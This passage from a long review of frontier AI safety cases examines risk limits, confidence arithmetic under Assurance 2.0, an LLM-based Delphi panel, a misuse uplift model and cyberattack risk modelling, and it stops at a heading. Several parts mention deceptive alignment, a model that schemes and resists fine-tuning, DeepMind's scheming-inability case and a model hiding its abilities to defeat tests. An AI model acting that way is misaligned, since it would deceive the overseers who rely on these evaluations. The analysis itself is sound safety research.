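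The argument then covers two hazardous events, CBRN-related output and deceptive alignment, in which a system only pretends to share its developers' goals. For each, the claim is that developers have "sufficiently controlled" it, supported by claims that controls are sufficient during development, at deployment and afterwards. The evidence for these claims includes filtered training data, red-teaming and monitoring.

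The argument contains neither an acceptance criterion nor a probability of catastrophe. Taken literally, "does not lead to" means that the risk is zero, which no safety engineer would claim. "Sufficiently" is unclear in the same way as "unacceptable" in the cyber template, though that template at least has the apprentice line.

Feakins and colleagues leave many blanks for percentages, writing "X%" wherever a developer would insert a result. The blanks all concern the performance of particular controls, such as how much data filtering reduced harmful CBRN outputs compared with earlier models, or how much deliberative alignment reduced the risk of deceptive alignment. Filling them in would not produce a risk estimate, because the argument has no blank for the starting risk. A 90% reduction, for example, leaves a 2.5% chance of deceptive alignment if the chance was 25% to begin with, and 0.1%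 if it was 1%.

The case study uses special markers to show where a developer should justify its confidence in a step, for instance that the list of hazardous events is complete. It has no place for the other two things a decision-maker needs, the limit and the estimate.

It would be unfair to make too much of this, because the case study is a short illustration of how to cover a system's whole life, and the principle that the acceptable level comes first would be right even if the case study ignored it. In the nuclear industry, a regulator also supplies the figures, and the author of a safety case refers to them. But that would be a reason to leave the figure blank, as Feakins and colleagues did with everything else. A goal that the yearly chance of {catastrophic impact} is below {limit} would have been enough. As it stands, the case study does not support the hope that borrowing the engineers'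 method will by itself settle how much risk is acceptable.

### When the harm has no upper bound

The longer version of the critique also raises a problem with the common practice of multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity. Feakins and colleagues write that if a release had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction or total disempowerment, the severity would appear to be infinite.

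If severity is infinite, multiplying it by any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. A system with a one in a trillion chance of ending humanity then counts as just as risky as one with a 50% chance, and a safeguard that cut the probability a thousandfold would not change the result. Comparing options also fails if delay carries some chance of extinction too, because both risks are then infinite.

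Feakins and colleagues think the difficulty is eased by the British principle of reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", under which the risk owner can stop when the cost of a further safeguard would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. However, if the harm is infinitely bad, any reduction in its probability is infinitely valuable, so no cost is disproportionate. The owner would have to keep spending for ever or not release the system.

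The principle does work if the severity is finite, but it becomes very demanding. If an assessor counts extinction as eight billion deaths and values each life at $10 million, extinction costs $80 quadrillion. Lowering its probability by one in a million is then worth $80 billion, and a company could refuse a safeguard that achieved this only if it cost far more than that. Counting future generations as well would make the sum much larger.

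A simpler solution is to limit the probability of existential catastrophe directly, as Greenblatt's 0.25% limit does. An assessor can then check the limit without multiplying that probability by a value placed on humanity. Choosing 0.25% over 1% or 0.01% still requires a value judgement, but the person choosing only has to make a finite trade-off, as Greenblatt did.

### Long's objection

Feakins and colleagues are confident that some techniques from safety engineering will transfer to frontier AI. Eight months later, Austin Long, a PhD student from the same community who works in York's safety assurance group, questioned this in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (2026). He argues that it isn't clear how to use the engineers' methods on advanced AI, or whether they work, and that anyone who tries immediately runs into difficult scientific problems. These include problems in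 agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it means for a system to have goals and to reason about how to achieve them.

Estimating likelihood and severity is only one of the steps Long describes. Engineers first draw a boundary around the system, usually enclosing the parts they control. If the boundary is too narrow, nobody deals with some of the risks, and if it is too wide, the developer is responsible for things it can't influence. They then limit the claim to particular operating conditions, and usually to harm from intended use.

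All of these steps look difficult for a highly capable AI. An agent that could copy itself onto rented servers would be outside the boundary its developer drew. A general-purpose model has no fixed operating conditions, because people use it for whatever they like. Leaving out hostile use would remove most of the cyber template and the CBRN half of Feakins and colleagues' own case study. Engineers can estimate the likelihood of a valve failing from the records of similar valves, but no such records exist for AI systems more capable than today's, and no accepted theory predicts what goals such a system would have.

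Other work from the same autumn supports Long's view of the estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, still treated it as an open question what rigorous quantitative modelling of advanced AI should look like. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) went further, arguing that nobody knows even in theory how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

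Much of what Feakins and colleagues recommend doesn't depend on solving these problems. A company can keep a log of hazards, record why it accepted each remaining risk and collect evidence from the start of development without a theory of agency. Long's objection is also weaker for present-day misuse, where the attackers are human and some of the harms have precedents. It is strongest for scheming by very capable systems, where Feakins and colleagues offer the least beyond the word "sufficiently".

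The objection also doesn't apply to the risk limit itself, which people can set without an estimate. If Long is right, a developer who follows the engineers' procedure for a highly capable AI will reach the risk estimate but be unable to complete it. The system then fails the assessment, because the burden of proof is on the developer.

Westover doubts that this would happen in practice. If outside auditors had to find a company's safety case convincing before it could proceed, Westover expects that they would be under heavy pressure to let development continue, fall back on unprincipled judgements, and approve dangerous models. This would be easier if the case only had to show that the developer had "sufficiently controlled" the risk. If the limit were 0.25% and the case gave no estimate to compare with it, the auditors would be approving a system that had visibly not met the standard.

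## Putting probabilities on the claims of the cyber template

Westover feared that auditors would fall back on unprincipled judgements. One way to make those judgements more principled is to have people write down how likely each part of an argument is to be right. Steve Barrett and five colleagues tried this on a small piece of the cyber template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (February 2025).

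### Inside the claim or outside the argument

A developer can put a probability inside a claim, as in "the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is at most 0.1%", or attach one to the argument, as in "we are 95% confident that the argument supports this". Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If one in 20 such forecasts has been wrong, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% measures the reliability of the forecasting rather than anything about the weather.

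A developer can allow a higher probability of harm within a claim in exchange for a higher probability that the claim is true. Few arguments could support much confidence in a strong claim such as "The system poses no cyber risk." An argument for the weaker claim that "the probability of cyber misuse costing more than $X billion is no more than Z%" could deserve more confidence.

The cyber template's top claim contains no probability, so Barrett and colleagues attached probabilities to the argument and left the option of including one in the claim to future work. Any figure they calculate is therefore confidence that the system poses no "unacceptable" cyber risk. They acknowledge that "unacceptable" needs a definition, and suggest wording with blanks for a probability, a sum of money and a number of lives.

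### Shutting the system down within seven days

Their method is Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). The assessor first checks that the argument is logically sound, then looks for defeaters and either resolves each one or accepts it as a small residual risk. The assessor calculates probabilities only after these steps.

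The order matters because earlier methods had a poor record. Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway, examined 12 ways of calculating confidence in a safety case and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) suspect that those methods failed because they used probability to check the logic as well. Many people who write safety cases distrust quantitative methods altogether. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them for *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* By Barrett and colleagues' count, 13 had a negative view of these methods and one had a positive view.

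The cyber template relies on monitoring after release to deal with attacks that nobody has foreseen. Barrett and colleagues expand this into a claim that the developer will detect a new type of attack and take the system offline within seven days. Three smaller claims support it:

- monitoring detects the attack within one day
- the developer revises the safety case within five days
- the developer takes the system offline within one more day

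One side-claim is that there are no delays between the steps. Each of the three claims also needs evidence, such as a successful test of the shutdown procedure, and a side-claim that the evidence is reliable. An assessor therefore has to supply seven probabilities.

The details are hypothetical, but one of them improves on the template by giving a figure for severity, though still not for probability. A neighbouring claim is that a new type of attack would cost no more than $1 billion in those seven days.

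### A panel of language models

Some of the probabilities are easy to supply. For example, the test record shows whether the system scored below a certain level. Others require forecasting, such as predicting whether executives would withdraw a profitable product within a day.

For these, Barrett and colleagues used the Delphi method, which *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces to a 1963 paper by Dalkey and Helmer. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of the others' answers, and estimate again. Barrett and colleagues had no human experts available, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave them 40 different roles, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The panel went through up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final figure was an average weighted towards panellists whose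 answers had changed little.

They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were known, but not to the model. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters: its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. This is a fairly weak test, because a forecaster can be well calibrated by giving the average rate for every question, without knowing anything about any of them. The panel's answers were also less extreme than the humans'.

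Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel to estimate the probability that an investigation would uphold each of the eight doubts that Goemans and colleagues had listed in the template. They ran the whole procedure ten times.

| Doubt about the template | Average estimate | Standard deviation over ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation | 73% | 4 points |
| Cyber risks may outpace monitoring | 71% | 6 points |
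| Serious attacks may stay undisclosed | 69% | 5 points |
| Aggregated scores miss real capabilities | 68% | 5 points |
| Developers have little incentive to shut a system down | 67% | 6 points |
| Evaluators under pressure may choose biased tasks | 66% | 4 points |
| Developers can't see all the enhancements to a model | 62% | 7 points |
| The model schemes and resists fine-tuning | 19% | 5 points |

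The small variation between runs is a sign that the method is reproducible, as Barrett and colleagues say. But it is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because fifty copies of one model share the same blind spots. Seven of the estimates are also so close together that they hardly distinguish between the doubts.

The estimates still count against the template as published. If the doubts were independent, the chance that none of them is valid would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect that a developer could resolve most of the doubts with more work.

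Later work gives mixed support to panels of this kind. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* compared a language-model panel with human experts on a model of ransomware attacks. Their probabilities differed by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. But the language models sometimes estimated that an AI able to do a harder task would help attackers less than one able to do only an easier task, and their estimate of the total risk may have been too low. Participants at the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* pointed out that few human experts know both AI development and the area where the harm would occur, and that consulting them is expensive.

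### The two rules

Barrett and colleagues assumed values for the seven probabilities in the shutdown argument to show how the method works. They gave the three pieces of evidence 60%, 90% and 80%, the matching side-claims 80%, 90% and 70%, and the side-claim about delays 80%. The panel's estimates don't enter the confidence calculation.

Assurance 2.0 had two rules for combining such numbers. The product rule multiplies them:

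confidence in the claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ.

With the assumed values, this gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 17%.

The sum-of-doubts rule starts from the doubt in each part, which is 1 minus the confidence. The claim can fail only if at least one part fails, and the chance of that is at most the sum of the separate chances:

confidence in the claim ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

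Here the doubts add up to 150%. Since confidence can't be negative, the rule gives 0%. Although each of the seven values was at least 60%, the confidence in the shutdown claim is between zero and about one in six.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a target confidence of 95%. Under the sum-of-doubts rule, splitting the 5% doubt equally among the seven parts allows each 0.05/7, or about 0.71%, so each needs 99.29% confidence. Under the product rule, each needs the seventh root of 0.95, or about 99.27%. The two rules give nearly the same result when doubts are small.

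If each part had 95% instead, the claim would get 65% under the sum-of-doubts rule and 70% under the product rule. An argument with fifty parts would need about 99.9% for each part to reach 95% overall under either rule. Bloomfield and Rushby had worked through a larger example in which 256 items, each at 99%, gave 7% confidence in the top claim under the product rule and none under the sum-of-doubts rule.

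Barrett and colleagues call 99.3% extremely difficult to achieve, even for a fragment of one branch of the template. Probably no one could distinguish a 99% chance that executives would obey a shutdown procedure from a 99.9% chance.

The product rule assumes that the parts of an argument are independent, but the monitoring, the revision and the shutdown may all depend on the same team and budget. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly say that the sum-of-doubts rule also assumes independence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the rule is a lower bound that holds however the parts are related.

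Both rules also treat every part as necessary, so each extra claim lowers overall confidence. A developer who notices a hidden assumption and writes it down ends up with less confidence than one who leaves it out. Assurance 2.0 lets assessors adjust the numbers upwards for a more careful argument, but Barrett and colleagues consider such adjustments ad hoc and subjective. Neither rule raises confidence when a claim is supported in two different ways.

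### What the exercise was good for

Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence in a completed version of the template could easily fall to zero under these rules. They agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that the numbers are useful for comparisons and "what if" experiments but can't be trusted as absolute values. They can't say how much confidence is enough, since no standard for frontier AI sets a figure, but they warn that even 95% could be far too low for a high-risk system.

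They do think the process makes a safety case better. Writing out the shutdown argument exposed two weak points. Attackers sometimes exploit a vulnerability for a long time before anyone notices, which undermines the claim of detection within a day. And executives under pressure to keep the system online might not follow the shutdown procedure. With their assumed numbers, disproving the first doubt would raise confidence in the shutdown claim from 17% to 25%, while disproving the second would raise it only to 20%. After allowing for how likely each doubt is to hold and how much work it would take to investigate, they would start with the first. All the inputs are guesses, but this ranking could still be right even if the numbers are wrong.

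They want developers to invite outsiders to look for such doubts, because the people who write a safety case are trying to show that the system is safe. They compare the writers and the outsiders to a defence lawyer and a prosecutor, whose biases partly cancel out.

Assurance 2.0 requires a risk assessment for every doubt the developer decides to accept. If the doubt is whether monitoring would catch an unforeseen kind of attack, the developer has to estimate the likelihood and severity of that attack without knowing what it is, and how to do this remained unsolved. So even a method for measuring confidence in the argument requires the risk estimate that the template left out.

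### Different rules for different arguments

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the two rules for general use. They now choose a rule based on how the supporting claims relate to one another. They illustrate the options with three supporting claims in which an assessor has 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

| How the supporting claims relate | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
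|---|---|---|
| All necessary, relationship unknown | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All necessary and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each covers a separate, equal share of the concerns | Average | 85% |
| Each deals with the same concerns, but they overlap completely | The highest of the three | 90% |
| Each deals with the same concerns in an independent way | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

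The choice of rule matters more here than any of the three inputs. A developer who wanted a high figure could pick a rule that produces one, so a reviewer needs to check the reasons for the choice as well as the arithmetic.

The last row addresses the complaint that the old rules gave no credit for diverse support. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and an automated analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply the resulting 99.5% confidence by the assessor's confidence that the methods are independent. If that is 90%, the total falls to about 89.5%, which is lower than testing alone gave. A second supporting argument shouldn't reduce confidence, so an assessor would do better to keep the 95% in that case.

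The averaging rule looks too generous for the cyber template. Suppose a developer considers ten kinds of attack and is 95% confident, for each one, that it poses no unacceptable risk. The average is 95%, but if the ten claims are independent, the chance that all of them are true is about 60%. The average measures how much of the concern the developer has dealt with, whereas the template's claim is false if any of the ten is false.

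Bloomfield and Rushby find that multiplying the probabilities is correct for the shutdown argument, because its three steps form a chain in which each depends on the one before. Leaving out the side-claim about delays, they get 21.8%. The result is still low with the better theory because the assumed inputs were low.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) splits an assessor's opinion of each claim into three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This separates cases where strong evidence points both ways from cases with hardly any evidence, either of which could lead to a single estimate of 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby had already argued that such methods suit Assurance 2.0 poorly, because its assessors settle serious disbelief before they calculate anything. Diemert and colleagues describe an older scheme that uses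 no probabilities and instead counts how many of the listed doubts the developer has resolved. A developer who had resolved none of the template's eight doubts would score 0 out of 8, which is crude but unlikely to be mistaken for a precise measurement.

Reviewers have also used Assurance 2.0 on a real developer's argument. According to Rushby, Barrett and colleagues' taskforce at the British organisation Arcadia Impact externally reviewed Google DeepMind's case that its models were unable to scheme. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that DeepMind did not analyse how much confidence its claims needed. DeepMind called the doubts it listed important but expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind accepted the remaining risks, and objected that nobody can accept them while the doubts are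 unresolved. They recommend that reviewers ask a developer for its confidence in the top claim, or at least for the weakest parts of the argument, and form their own view before seeing the answer.

A follow-up, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), builds DeepMind's argument into a safety case for a company called RobotCorp. It replaces DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a numerical threshold for unacceptable harm, but the case is still too immature for a confidence figure.

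### Argument error and very small limits

How much confidence a developer needs depends on the limit, and for very small limits the answer is almost all of it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give the general reason. An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The overall probability is

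P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound.

Suppose a developer argues that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is one in ten million, the limit that Buhl and colleagues used as an example. An assessor is 95% confident in the argument and thinks the chance would be 1% a year if it were unsound. The overall chance is

0.0000001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0005,

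or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. If the developer had shown that the risk was zero on a sound argument, the result would be practically the same.

| Confidence in the argument | Overall yearly chance | Compared with one in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 times higher |
| 99% | about 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 times higher |
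| 99.9% | about 1 in 100,000 | 100 times higher |
| 99.999% | about 1 in 5 million | twice as high |

By the sum-of-doubts rule, an argument with only seven parts would reach 99.999% confidence if the doubt in each part were about 1 in 700,000. But 95% confidence would be enough to meet the 0.1% limit that Clymer and colleagues used as an example, and the resulting risk would be half that limit.

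The 1% is invented, and the overall chance of catastrophe depends heavily on it. If the chance of catastrophe when the argument is unsound were one in a million instead, the overall chance would be about 1 in 7 million. Ord and colleagues consider this probability the hardest part of the formula to estimate. A developer who wants to rely on it being tiny needs a reason to think so, and that reason is a second argument that could also be wrong.

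Ord and colleagues consider a report that estimates a risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of the catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million. They think a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. By one estimate, journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

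Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator at CERN, but they also examine the safety argument for an older one, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared that the older machine could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Physicists put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that the argument was flawed, more than a million times the upper limit they had calculated. The argument was in fact flawed, because it counted the Earth's survival as evidence of safety although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate was less than one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion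 still held, but the experts who relied on the original report had not noticed the problem.

One objection is that doubt about an argument could equally mean that the risk is lower than estimated. That is true of a moderate risk, but an estimate of one in a billion leaves hardly any room for the risk to be lower. Another objection is that Ord and colleagues may be wrong themselves. They reply that even with a 90% chance that people should take such reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in ten million.

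They conclude that it is still possible to establish that a risk is tiny by making several independent arguments, so that a catastrophe requires all of them to fail. Suppose the AI developer above had two, each with a 95% chance of being sound. Both would be unsound only 0.25% of the time, and the overall chance would fall from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 40,000. Physicists used a similar approach for the Large Hadron Collider. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would decay at once, and that if they did not, cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. AI developers may find independence harder to achieve, since a model that deliberately hid its abilities could defeat several kinds of test at once.

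### How aircraft get by with 90%

Aircraft regulators want catastrophic failures to be as rare as one in a billion flight-hours, and no assessor could have that much confidence in a safety argument. Bloomfield and Rushby explain how certification can work anyway. Their explanation begins with a claim that the system has no dangerous faults at all. If the claim is true, the system never fails dangerously, so the chance of failure on each use is

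(1 − confidence in the claim) × (chance of failure if there is a fault).

Engineers who want a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 must demonstrate that rate entirely by testing if they have no confidence in the claim. If they are 90% confident in it, they only need to show that a faulty system would fail less than once in 100 uses, which takes a tenth of the testing.

The calculation also changes when the requirement is no catastrophe in the whole life of an aircraft type. If there is a 90% chance that the design has no dangerous faults, there is at least a 90% chance that it will never fail, however many flights it makes. The other 10% is a serious worry for a regulator who certifies ten types, since one of them would probably have a fault. Experience in service helps with part of this problem. If regulators start with at least 90% confidence, they can make useful predictions for roughly ten times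 as many flights as the type has already completed safely. They can therefore approve a small fleet for a few months, then a larger one, and correct any faults that appear.

Gradually widening access to an AI model follows the same logic, and it could help with harms that show up in small incidents first. But it requires high confidence at the start and years of operating the same system. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that confidence has to be justified by how a system was designed, and that machine-learning systems may lack the structure to support it.

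## Estimating harm with the misuse uplift model and scenario-based risk models

A board needs an estimate of how much harm the system might do, as well as a confidence figure for how far to trust the argument. Misuse is probably the easiest AI risk to estimate, because the attackers are people and some of their crimes have precedents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) includes such an estimate in its safety case. It limits expected harm, whereas the 2024 paper that Clymer also led used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe as its example.

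### A threshold called T

The hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could meaningfully help people cause some large-scale harm, so the developer can't use the cyber template's inability argument. It relies on safeguards, such as training the assistant to refuse harmful requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and banning accounts. The top-level claim is that, with these safeguards, the assistant doesn't cause expected harm above a threshold T. Clymer and colleagues leave the unit of harm open but suggest yearly deaths or financial damage.

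This is a big improvement on "no unacceptable risk", because the claim concerns a quantity and the safety case includes a method for estimating it. But Clymer and colleagues never give T a value, although the decisions to release the assistant and to restrict it later both depend on T. They write that the developer should begin by converting the qualitative risk levels in its safety policy into numbers, but they don't do this for any actual policy.

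### How the uplift model works

The model covers novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. Experts on the threat estimate how many attempts novices make each year, how much damage a success does on average, and how long people try before giving up. They also estimate how the chance of success grows with the time spent, both for people without an assistant and for people with one that has no safeguards.

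Paid testers then measure how much time the safeguards add for a user, and the developer shifts the second curve later by that amount. If a novice with an unrestricted assistant would have a 5% chance of success after 100 days, and the safeguards add 60 days, the novice reaches a 5% chance after 160 days.

The expected yearly harm in each situation is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the average damage per success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long people persist. The integral is simply the average chance of success. The uplift is the difference between two such figures:

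U = R(assistant with safeguards) − R(no assistant).

In the invented example below, people give up after one of three periods.

| Time before giving up | Share of attempts | Success with no assistant | Success with a safeguarded assistant | Success with an unrestricted assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 6 months | 30% | 1% | 1.2% | 4% |
| 2 years | 10% | 7% | 8.4% | 15% |
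| Average | | 1% | 1.2% | 3% |

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and each success does $1 billion of damage. The expected harm is $200 million a year with no assistant and $240 million with the safeguarded one, so the uplift is $40 million a year. Without safeguards, the expected harm would be $600 million and the uplift $400 million.

### A misprint in the formula

In the paper, the formula for the risk with no assistant contains the wrong success curve. It uses the one for the unrestricted assistant. Clymer and colleagues define a curve for people with no assistant, p_none(t), but it doesn't appear in any of their four equations. The corrected form is

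R(no assistant) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt.

With the figures above, the printed formula gives $240 million − $600 million, an uplift of minus $360 million. Safeguards can only slow people down, so a safeguarded assistant never gives a higher chance of success than an unrestricted one, and the printed formula can never give an uplift above zero. Anyone who copied it would pass every assistant, whatever the value of T. The mistake is surely a slip, because the prose describes the step correctly.

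The corrected formula can also give a negative result if the safeguards add more time than the assistant saves, because a novice who keeps using the assistant then does worse than one who never uses it. In practice, most people would stop using it. A careful developer would therefore use whichever success curve is higher at each point in time, so that hypothetical losses among some users don't cancel real gains among others.

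### Different risks with the same expected harm

An expected value is an average over good and bad outcomes, so an uplift of $40 million a year can describe very different risks.

| Yearly chance | Damage if it happens | How often, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $40 million | every year |
| 4% | $1 billion | once in 25 years |
| 0.04% | $100 billion | once in 2,500 years |
| 0.004% | $1 trillion | once in 25,000 years |

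If T were $50 million, all four would pass. If the limit were instead a 0.1% yearly chance of at least $1 billion in damage, only the 4% risk would fail, at 40 times the limit. Many people would worry most about the last row, since an economy can absorb a loss of $1 billion far more easily than one of $1 trillion.

The developer may not even know which row describes its system, because D is an average. If one success in 1,000 did $500 billion of damage and the others did about $500 million each, the average would still be about $1 billion. In the example, the assistant adds 0.04 successes a year, so it would add one $500 billion disaster every 25,000 years on average. These disasters would account for about half of the expected harm, but the developer couldn't tell that from the $40 million total.

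Expected harm has the advantage over a limit on probability that it can be added across domains. Ten domains with an uplift of $40 million each have a combined uplift of $400 million, however the risks are related, whereas ten risks of 0.1% can combine to anything between 0.1% and 1%. Expected harm also counts all deaths, with no minimum cut-off. It is probably sensible to limit both expected harm and probability, much as the British nuclear regulator limits both individual risk and large accidents. The safety case would then need a claim about the chance of a very large loss as well as its claim about T.

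### Three months' warning

Safeguards that work at release may fail later, when far more people are looking for weaknesses. The developer in the example therefore promises to keep testing them and to correct the problem within a month if the estimated risk is rising toward T. As a last resort, it would restrict access to the assistant.

To see whether a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which the safeguards suddenly stop working altogether. In their example, the risk takes three months to cross T, because an attempt takes a long time and even people who are already halfway through don't succeed at once. If the month starts when the developer notices the failure, the developer has about two months to notice it.

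The three months are only limited reassurance, because they follow from example settings and a stricter T would leave less time. The simulation also assumes that the failure doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, although news of it might well attract more people. Clymer and colleagues admit that the approach doesn't work for harms that a person could cause within days, and leave those as an open question.

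Whoever sets T also has to specify whether it limits total harm or only the uplift. The uplift model subtracts the harm that would have happened anyway, but the simulation's pseudo-code counts the damage from all successful attempts. With T at $100 million, the invented assistant passes if T applies to the uplift of $40 million and fails if it applies to the total of $240 million.

### Assumptions that are false but conservative

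Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model, "some of which are false, but all of which can be made conservative". They don't say which are false, but two are easy to doubt.

One assumption is that a fixed number of attempts happens each year, whether or not the assistant exists. If the assistant encouraged people and attempts rose from 20 to 30, the expected harm with it would be $360 million and the uplift $160 million, four times the original figure. A conservative estimate would count the extra attempts only in the half of the formula with the assistant. Using 30 attempts in both halves would give an uplift of only $60 million, because it would also raise the estimated harm without the assistant.

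The model also assumes that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An assistant might help someone do more damage with a successful attempt, but D is the same in both halves of the formula.

Even with sound assumptions, the estimated uplift is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the true chance of success without an assistant were 0.8% instead of 1%, the uplift would double to $80 million, and if it were 1.2%, the uplift would be zero. Nobody can estimate the success rate of a crime that has rarely or never happened to within 0.2 percentage points. The errors may partly cancel if the same experts estimate both curves, but a developer can't count on that.

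Clymer and colleagues call their misuse uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and urge caution wherever a safety case depends on its details. They think an uncertain model is generally better than none. They also warn that a developer who is too conservative at every step risks raising false alarms and burdening companies needlessly.

Finally, the calculation covers only one route to harm. The safety case also needs a claim that the assistant can't raise the risk above T in any other way. That claim is as important to the safety case as the model, but it isn't quantified, and the only evidence for it is expert judgement about the results of capability tests.

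### Splitting an attack into steps

SaferAI, a Paris-based non-profit, has tried to replace the single success curve with more detailed models. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a team led by its researcher Malcolm Murray modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Steve Barrett, who had led the attempt to put probabilities on the cyber template, was a co-author.

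The team chose the nine scenarios by combining types of attacker, target and method, then favouring combinations that were historically common and realistic, and in which AI was likely to help. This approach is reasonable for advising companies on their defences, but it suits a safety case less well because the frontier AI attacks that worry people most may have no precedent.

Each model multiplies four factors:

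yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

For each scenario the team first estimated a baseline, the damage in a world where AI gives attackers no useful help. The published example is ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, here against firms with 75 to 250 employees. The baseline is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

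Setting a baseline such as the figure of ten groups takes a lot of judgement. From public reports, the team estimated that about 700 partners work with the main ransomware gangs and assumed that 200 of them are teams of about ten people. It assumed that 40% of those teams attack firms of this size, that 40% of those both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those break in by the route in the scenario, which leaves about ten. The plausible range is 1 to 40 groups, and varying this number alone moves the total from about $10 million to about $410 million.

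The estimated number of attempts is no more certain. Three methods gave 150, 350 and 400 a year, and the team chose 200 because it trusted the lowest estimate most. The team could check the result against actual ransom payments, which would be impossible for a catastrophe that has never happened. If everyone in the business earned as much as these ten groups, yearly payments would total about $600 million. One firm counted $813 million in actual payments in 2024.

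To estimate the attack's chance of success, the team divided it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 tactics. The ransomware model uses 11 of them, such as getting into the network, gaining higher privileges and locking the files. The attack fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, given success at the step before. The model treats two steps as certain to succeed, and the chances for the other nine multiply to 6.4%.

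### From test scores to probabilities

The team then estimated how AI changes each factor, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. The team ranked the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and picked five. For each of the five, it asked experts how likely the criminals would be to succeed at a given step if an AI could solve that task and every easier one.

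Experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They did this in two rounds with a discussion in between, a variant of the Delphi method. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked Cybench scores to risk estimates in this way and found that the models of the time gave attackers a slight uplift.

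The procedure can take an expert weeks or months. The ransomware model has ten factors to estimate at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to supply 50 sets of figures. The team approached 43 experts, and the nine who agreed covered only the ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the team used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different experts, and one human expert reviewed its figures for implausible values.

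To save effort, the team also didn't ask about steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes the same rule. A single step at 85% can become only about 1.2 times as likely to succeed. But in the ransomware model, the team left four steps at their baseline values for every level of AI. If four steps at 85% all became certain, the attack would be almost twice as likely to succeed.

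The benchmarks are less closely linked to the crimes than the procedure implies, and neither suits every step. In the risk model, for example, the size of a ransom depends on an AI's Cybench score, partly because some of the puzzles involve cryptography, but the team thinks ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark.

### Results and ranges

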